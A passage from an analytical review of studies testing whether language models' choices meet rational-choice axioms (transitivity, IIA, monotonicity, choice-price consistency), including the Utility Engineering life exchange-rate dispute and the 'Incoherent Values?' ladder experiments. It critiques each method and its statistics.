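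The order of the two situations had a much larger effect than that. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the order changed the moral ranking or the pattern of violations. In one block, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrong in one order and second to last in the other. This is hard to defend as moral flexibility, because the situations were the same.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, which hid most of this. After averaging, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, also the most common pattern in people. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

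That result also matters for the proposal by Chawla and colleagues, who collected answers under four wordings and in both orders. If a model ranks the options differently under each wording, a mixture fitted to the pooled answers will contain several rankings, but a user who sees only one wording will not encounter all of them.

### Does reasoning make models more consistent?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether language models comply with the four axioms that together imply expected utility. Models that reasoned before answering complied more than models that didn't, in several model families and sizes.

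- **Completeness:** the model gives a definite answer and keeps it when the two options change places.
- **Transitivity:** its answers about three options contain no cycle.
- **Continuity:** the model chooses between $20 for certain and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five, it should switch to the lottery once and not switch back.
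- **Independence:** if the model prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery should not reverse its preference. Despite the similar name, this differs from IIA, which concerns options added to the menu.

The completeness test would detect the position bias described above, but Buchanan and Foster's completeness index checks only that the model chooses something on the menu. This difference could be one reason why Tak and colleagues call the use of non-reasoning models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded", while Buchanan and Foster consider such models mostly rational.

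The other two tests, continuity and independence, are less demanding than their names suggest. Their prompts told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so it could pass by calculating averages correctly. In the sample question for independence, both lotteries paid $10 with probability 33 percent, and otherwise one paid $30 and the other $20. The lottery with the $30 prize is better whatever one's attitude to risk, so this question tests little more than dominance.

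Passing the axioms also didn't guarantee a sensible response to each attribute. Tak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B with reasoning for most of their later experiments. Its choices between a sure amount and a gamble followed expected value closely. But when it chose between money now and more money later, it required less extra money for longer delays. The larger Qwen3-8B correctly required more. Varying only the delay reveals this fault even if the model's choices contain no cycles or reversals.

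The researchers also asked models to act as if they felt an emotion, which lowered their compliance slightly and sometimes changed their choices drastically. With a prompt describing fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds. More reasoning can also make a model better at applying a bad premise, as when Qwen3-8B, told to be angry, answered that it was indifferent between $20 and $30 because an angry person might be too upset to care.

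### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People often choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. A preregistered experiment reported on an online forum in 2026 tested for the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets, plus eight pairs in which one bet dominated the other. Each model chose between the two bets in one conversation and named a selling price for each bet in two others. Three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions brought the total to 25,920 calls.

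Let c be the share of answers that choose the safe bet, and v the probability that a price given for the safe bet exceeds one given for the long shot. The rate of disagreement is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If a model chooses the safe bet 80 percent of the time but prices it higher 35 percent of the time, the rate at which its choices and prices disagree is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

| Main prompt format | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
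|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |

The models made the human kind of reversal four to five times as often as the opposite kind. Random guessing would produce both kinds equally often, so it does not explain this pattern, even though the total of 48.4 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The models also rarely disagreed with themselves when one bet dominated the other, so they were able to compare bets.

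Switching among several consistent rankings doesn't explain the result either, unless the question affects which ranking the model uses. If the same mixture of rankings produced both the choices and the prices, c and v would be equal. The gap between c and v means that choices and prices must disagree at least 34.2 percent of the time at the lowest setting and 27.1 percent at the highest. Reasoning thus removed more of the random disagreement than of the systematic disagreement.

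The forum report has had less scrutiny than the human experiments, and its author asked readers to criticize the method. The two reasoning settings may also differ in more than the amount of reasoning, since each developer defines its own. Still, all four models moved in the same direction. A business that uses a model both to recommend deals and to set prices for them could sell an item at a low price just after the model had advised keeping it.

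### How well language models meet each assumption

The rows follow the table for people given earlier, with one addition at the end.

| Assumption | How well language models satisfy it | How the tests differ from the human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Well for portfolios (0.857 to 1.000) and gambles, less well for moral choices (36 of 60 sets) | Models read the odds as numbers, while Tversky's students saw a disc |
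| Agreement between choosing and pricing | Poorly, with 48% disagreement at the lowest reasoning setting and 31% at the highest | Each answer came from a separate conversation, while each person gave both answers |
| Dominance | Perfectly for portfolios | The portfolios had two clearly stated numbers, while people also judged pictures and sometimes read carelessly |
| IIA | Poorly, with odds changing by a factor of 1.2 to 15 | The added portfolio was worse than both others, while the decoys shown to people were worse than only one |
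| Regularity | Hardly tested, though Jev showed no attraction effect | Jev answered classification questions, while people chose products |
| GARP | Almost perfectly for large models, with CCEIs of at least 0.999, and less well for small ones | The models divided money between two goods, while the 13% pass rate for people comes from budgets with three |
| Law of demand | Well for most models, with 21 of 28 preferring cheaper hotel rooms | The models picked one item, so a fixed budget could not produce the result by itself |
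| Order of the options doesn't matter | Poorly for close choices, with position deciding 42% of those between equally good portfolios | The human table has no matching row |

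## Graded changes in outcomes: the dispute over whether language models have coherent values

Each portfolio in the previous section consisted of two numbers. Some researchers have instead asked language models to choose between outcomes that have little in common, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 percent fall in global poverty. If a model's answers fit one stable ranking, it arguably has values of some kind. Researchers disagree about whether the answers fit such a ranking, and much of the dispute concerns how the answers change as an outcome gets gradually better.

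### Fitting a utility function to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that language models have coherent values in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 outcomes in a sentence each, showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and it answered each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

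Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers fitted each model's utilities to 8,965 of them, favoring pairs that looked close. They gave each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ², which implies

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is a random utility model with normal noise instead of the logit's Gumbel noise. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model chooses x 76 percent of the time.

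Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predicted choices between pairs left out of the fitting. They report an accuracy of 92.0 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. Across models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Cycles fell below 1 percent in the largest models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

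Random answers could not produce this fit, so it is evidence that the choices follow a ranking. But the fitting method gives each sentence its own utility, without requiring a better version of an outcome to have a higher utility. A language model that ranked mild happiness above great happiness could still fit perfectly.

### The exchange rate between lives

The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this figure from fitted curves. For N lives in a given country, they used

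U(N) = a ln N + b.

If both countries have the same slope a, one life in Japan is worth e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a) lives in the United States. With a slope of 1 and a difference of 2.3 between the b values, that is about ten lives. Halving the slope would raise it to about 100. A slight preference between countries can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate when a model responds only weakly to the number of lives. The earlier hotel valuations became absurd for a similar reason, since the price coefficient was close to zero.

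Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the finding depended on forcing a choice. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle and on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. On the four-point scale, it favored some countries over others, much as in the original study.

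Khan and colleagues conclude that the inequality comes mainly from the forced choice, but Mazeika and colleagues expected a model to deny such preferences if asked outright. Either could be right. Developers train chatbots not to rank nationalities, so a neutral answer may only reflect that training, but a forced answer may only break a tie between options the model values equally. A habit of answering "A" can't explain the original result, because averaging over both orders of the options turns that habit into an even split.

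Unequal numbers would help to settle this. A model could be asked to choose between saving one person in Japan, saving five in the United States, and answering "no preference". It should save the five if it values lives equally, and the one if it values them at the reported exchange rate. If it answered "no preference", it would seem to be using the neutral option to avoid the question.

The experiment concerns only the exchange rates, so it does not call the 92 percent accuracy into question. But Khan and colleagues also found similar instability when they gave five models survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its label, often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

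Mazeika and colleagues had run their own robustness checks and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and when prompts contained typing errors, different option labels or long passages of unrelated computer code. These results are compatible with the others, because every check kept the forced choice between two outcomes. GPT-4o's ranking seems stable within that format, but it may not carry over to another.

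### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a different test. Suppose a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, and A⁺ has more of whatever makes A good. The model should then prefer A⁺ to B. If it chooses B over A⁺, its preferences form a cycle: A⁺ over A, A over B, and B over A⁺.

The researchers took outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from the researchers' lab, MINT, gives one of these seven-step ladders in full. The original outcome, in the middle, is that a person is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

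Some outcomes cannot form a ladder. The researchers left out single events, such as abolishing the Electoral College, and outcomes that differ only in amount, such as receiving $10 or $50. Excluding outcomes that differ only in amount removed the cases most like the price tests in earlier sections.

They produced 146 ladders and rewrote 35 of them after human review. GPT-5.5 then audited all 146:

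- **Pairs:** it had to prefer the higher tier in at least 95 percent of direct comparisons within a ladder, and 123 ladders passed.
- **Property:** it judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 ladders passed clearly and 22 failed. The researchers kept the other 115, for which the evidence was inconclusive.
- **Ranking:** it had to put all seven shuffled tiers in exactly the right order, and 109 ladders passed.

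One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The property check is the weakest, since most ladders may change more than one property at a time. That would be a serious problem for estimating the effect of happiness alone, but it matters less here. If a model itself prefers tier 7 to tier 6, but chooses an outside option over tier 7 and not over tier 6, its preferences form a cycle regardless of how many properties changed.

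For the main test, each tier competed against 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder. Every pair appeared in 20 trials, ten in each order, which came to about 420,000 questions per model. A ladder and one outside statement give a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

In one failure shown in MINT's slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, had to choose between a tier of the happiness ladder and saving an alligator from death. The chance that it chose the person's happiness fell from tier 3 to tier 4, and again from tier 6 to tier 7.

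### What the models did

When models chose between two tiers from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. When they compared tiers with the outside statements, only 59.5 percent of curves never fell. The table gives percentages for all 16 configurations, and its last column shows the share of curves with a statistically significant rise on a standard test for ordered trends.

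| Model | Reasoning | Direct comparisons correct | Ladders with every direct comparison correct | Curves that never fell | Curves with a rising trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 98.2 | 72 | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| | Off | 98.8 | 74 | 76.0 | 63.5 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | On | 97.5 | 49 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| | Off | 98.6 | 63 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | On | 94.2 | 20 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
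| | Off | 97.7 | 47 | 71.9 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2 | 79 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| | Off | 98.4 | 56 | 54.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4 | 85 | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| | Off | 99.0 | 70 | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5 | 64 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| | Off | 95.8 | 24 | 25.3 | 86.1 |
| Mistral Small | On | 98.9 | 68 | 59.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 95.9 | 34 | 60.0 | 81.5 |
| Ministral 3B | Off | 90.8 | 12 | 58.2 | 83.6 |
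| GLM-4.5 Base | Off | not measured | not measured | 10.1 | 87.4 |

Of the six models tested with and without reasoning, five had a larger share of curves that never fell when reasoning was on. The three GPT-5.4 models gained between 17 and 33 percentage points, and Nano with reasoning had a higher share than the full GPT-5.4 without it. Opus and Nemotron gained only 4 and 2 points, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost 9, so the large benefit may be specific to GPT-5.4.

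Size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full model, with or without reasoning, and Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, matched the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the answers of larger ones may make the small models more coherent. Their results don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale, but they hardly refute it, because Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models on a different measure, and six of the 16 configurations in this study belong to one family.

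Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average was 68 percent for ladders about life and species and 38 percent for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that simple noise would have spread the failures evenly across subjects. But noise could also produce uneven failures, because it causes more reversals when a choice is close, and some subjects may contain more close choices. The categories are also small, with four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

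### Flat curves and noisy ones

A model that did not respond to the property at all could score 100 percent, because a flat curve never falls. For example, a model that always answers "A" has a win rate of exactly 0.5 at every tier. The constrained travel network described earlier met its requirement in much the same way, by not responding to cost.

Some evidence supports this worry. Ajayi and colleagues describe the average curves of Opus, the top scorer, as notably flat. With reasoning on, Opus had the highest share of curves that never fell and the lowest share with a rising trend. Across the 16 configurations, the two shares correlate at about −0.54. For all three GPT-5.4 models, turning reasoning on raised the share of curves that never fell and lowered the share with a rising trend, so part of the apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter curves.

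However, a flat curve can be sensible. If the outside statement is far better or far worse than every tier, the model should make the same choice all seven times. This probably explains many of Opus's flat curves, because its choice of the better tier in over 98 percent of direct comparisons shows that it clearly did not ignore the property. Nemotron without reasoning still has a more convincing profile than Opus, with 71.9 percent of its curves never falling and 89.6 percent rising significantly.

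Noise has the opposite effect and can make a consistent model fail. Suppose a model is indifferent between two tiers and an outside statement, so it chooses each tier over the statement with probability 0.5. In 20 independent trials per tier, the two tiers tie 12.5 percent of the time, and the higher tier appears to do worse in half of the remaining cases, or about 44 percent of samples. With seven such tiers, the curve avoids falling only about 0.2 percent of the time. A model that always answers "A" therefore scores 100 percent and one that answers at random scores almost zero, although both ignore the property.

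The trials were not in fact independent, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, where a model usually repeats its answer to an identical question. Twenty trials then amount to little more than two answers, one for each order. They report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so sampling noise probably caused far fewer reversals than the 44 percent figure would suggest. Many of the dips may instead be repeatable reactions to particular wording. Writing each tier in several ways and averaging the results would show whether the dips persist.

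The lowest score, 10.1 percent, came from GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The paper's appendix attributes this score to strong trends in the wrong direction, but the trend test counts only rises, and it detected one in 87.4 percent of this model's curves. Small dips in curves that mostly rise are a likelier explanation. The researchers read this model's choices from its word probabilities, which seldom tie exactly, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail. Among the finished assistants, the lowest score was 25.3 percent.

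### The trend and prediction checks

Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the objection that their pass-or-fail test is too strict. In one reply, they fitted each observed curve with the closest curve that never falls or never rises, which explained 93.2 percent of the variation on average. For example, a curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90 fails the test because of the drop from 0.50 to 0.45, which is one answer out of 20. A never-falling curve still explains 99.7 percent of its variation. The measure helps identify such near misses, though a steadily falling curve scores as well as a steadily rising one.

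The trend test does account for direction, and 77.2 percent of curves passed it. But it treats repeated answers to the same question as separate evidence. If a model picked the ladder statement only at tier 7, and only in one of the two orders, the test would count ten wins in 20 trials at that tier and none in the 120 trials below it. That would look like overwhelming evidence of a trend, although the model changed its answer to only one of 14 distinct questions.

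For the prediction check, the researchers fitted a logit to 80 percent of the pairings for each ladder:

P(ladder statement wins) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c),

where t is the tier and γ_c allows for the strength of outside statement c. They then predicted the remaining pairings. If one picks a win and a loss at random, the fitted model gave the win a higher probability 91.8 percent of the time. With the tier labels shuffled, this figure was 66.4 percent, because knowing the outside statement helps by itself. The tier improved predictions significantly for 95.1 percent of combinations of ladder and model.

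These checks show that models respond to the tiers, usually in the right direction, but not whether a particular dip is a real reversal. The paper defines two measures that address this more directly, a resampling test and a count of statistically significant falls, but doesn't report their results.

### Why direct comparisons look so much better

The gap between 97.3 and 59.5 percent comes partly from how the two figures are calculated. The first counts single comparisons, including easy ones between the top and bottom tiers, while the second requires six steps in a row without a fall. If each step had an independent 8.3 percent chance of falling, 59.5 percent of curves would pass. Under a similar all-or-nothing standard for direct comparisons, models got every comparison right in only 54 percent of ladders. That standard is harder because it involves 42 answers per ladder, but the result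 shows that the 97.3 and 59.5 percent figures are not comparable. The audit also favored direct comparison by keeping only ladders that another language model had ranked correctly.

Even so, the arithmetic doesn't explain all of the falls. GPT-5.4 with reasoning made no mistakes in direct comparisons on 85 of the 100 ladders. The other 15 ladders supply 15 percent of its curves, but 41.4 percent of its curves fell at some point, so at least 26 percent of all its curves fell even though they came from ladders it had ranked perfectly. This should be rare if GPT-5.4 used one fixed utility for each sentence.

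The form of the question probably matters. A direct comparison puts two nearly identical sentences side by side, so the only difference is easy to see. When the alternative is an alligator's life, the model has to compare different kinds of things, and nothing in the question shows that the happiness could have been milder or stronger.

This also fits the perfect monotonicity scores for portfolios, which came from direct comparisons too. A third option doesn't always cause problems. The same models passed the continuity test against a fixed portfolio, but there they could compare return with return and risk with risk. They seem to have difficulty when the options share no obvious scale.

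Nobody has given these ladders to human participants, so the results can't show that language models are less coherent than people. Ajayi and colleagues assume a coherent chooser would score near 100 percent, but many people would probably fall short of that too, since few pass GARP exactly.

### Trade-offs and evidence in small steps

The results of other experiments with graded changes depend just as much on the method. In *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion or reduced computing power, with its severity set from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time instead. The researchers tested eight models on six such penalties and rewards, with 50 answers at each level.

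They fitted a logit with intercept β₀ and slope β₁ to the choice of 3, which puts the switching point at −β₀/β₁. With values of 3 and −0.5, for example, a model would give up the extra point once the severity passed 6. Intensity had a significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and stimulus, and 15 had a switching point within the range. By the researchers' stricter classification, only 5 showed a coherent trade-off and 26 showed none. (Those 5 are 10.4 percent of the total, although the paper's introduction gives 8.3 percent.)

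Mikaelson and colleagues infer that current models lack unified preferences, but they also told the model in the prompt that its goal was to maximize points. A model that chose 3 every time may have been following that instruction. Its flat response would count as no trade-off in their study but would get a perfect score in the ladder study, so neither result is very informative until the tester knows why the response is flat.

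Models also have trouble with graded changes when no preferences are involved. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the probability of an event while strengthening the evidence for or against it in four steps. The estimate should keep moving in one direction. In English, it moved the wrong way in 28 to 33 percent of comparisons for five models, including Opus 4.6, and the rate reached 47 percent for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. The same five models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in only 0 to 10 percent of cases.

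If models often misjudge which way a small change in evidence points, some of the reversals on the ladders could come from a general weakness with graded descriptions rather than from unstable values. The comparison is only suggestive, because the similar error rates across models and languages could also mean that some of the evidence was ambiguous.

Cho and Koshiyama report a strong effect of question type as well. They asked models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure, and defined a bias score as

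success − (100 − failure).

GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0, which they call optimistic. Its score was −37.4 when they asked how strongly it would recommend acting and not acting, and +21.1 when they asked how significant the opportunities and risks were.

The changes are large, but "optimism" is a misleading name for what changed. The formula adds the two answers and subtracts 100, so a model that gave success an 80 percent chance and failure 20 percent would score zero, however unjustified its confidence. GPT-5.4's −37.4 means it tended not to recommend either course, not that it had become pessimistic.
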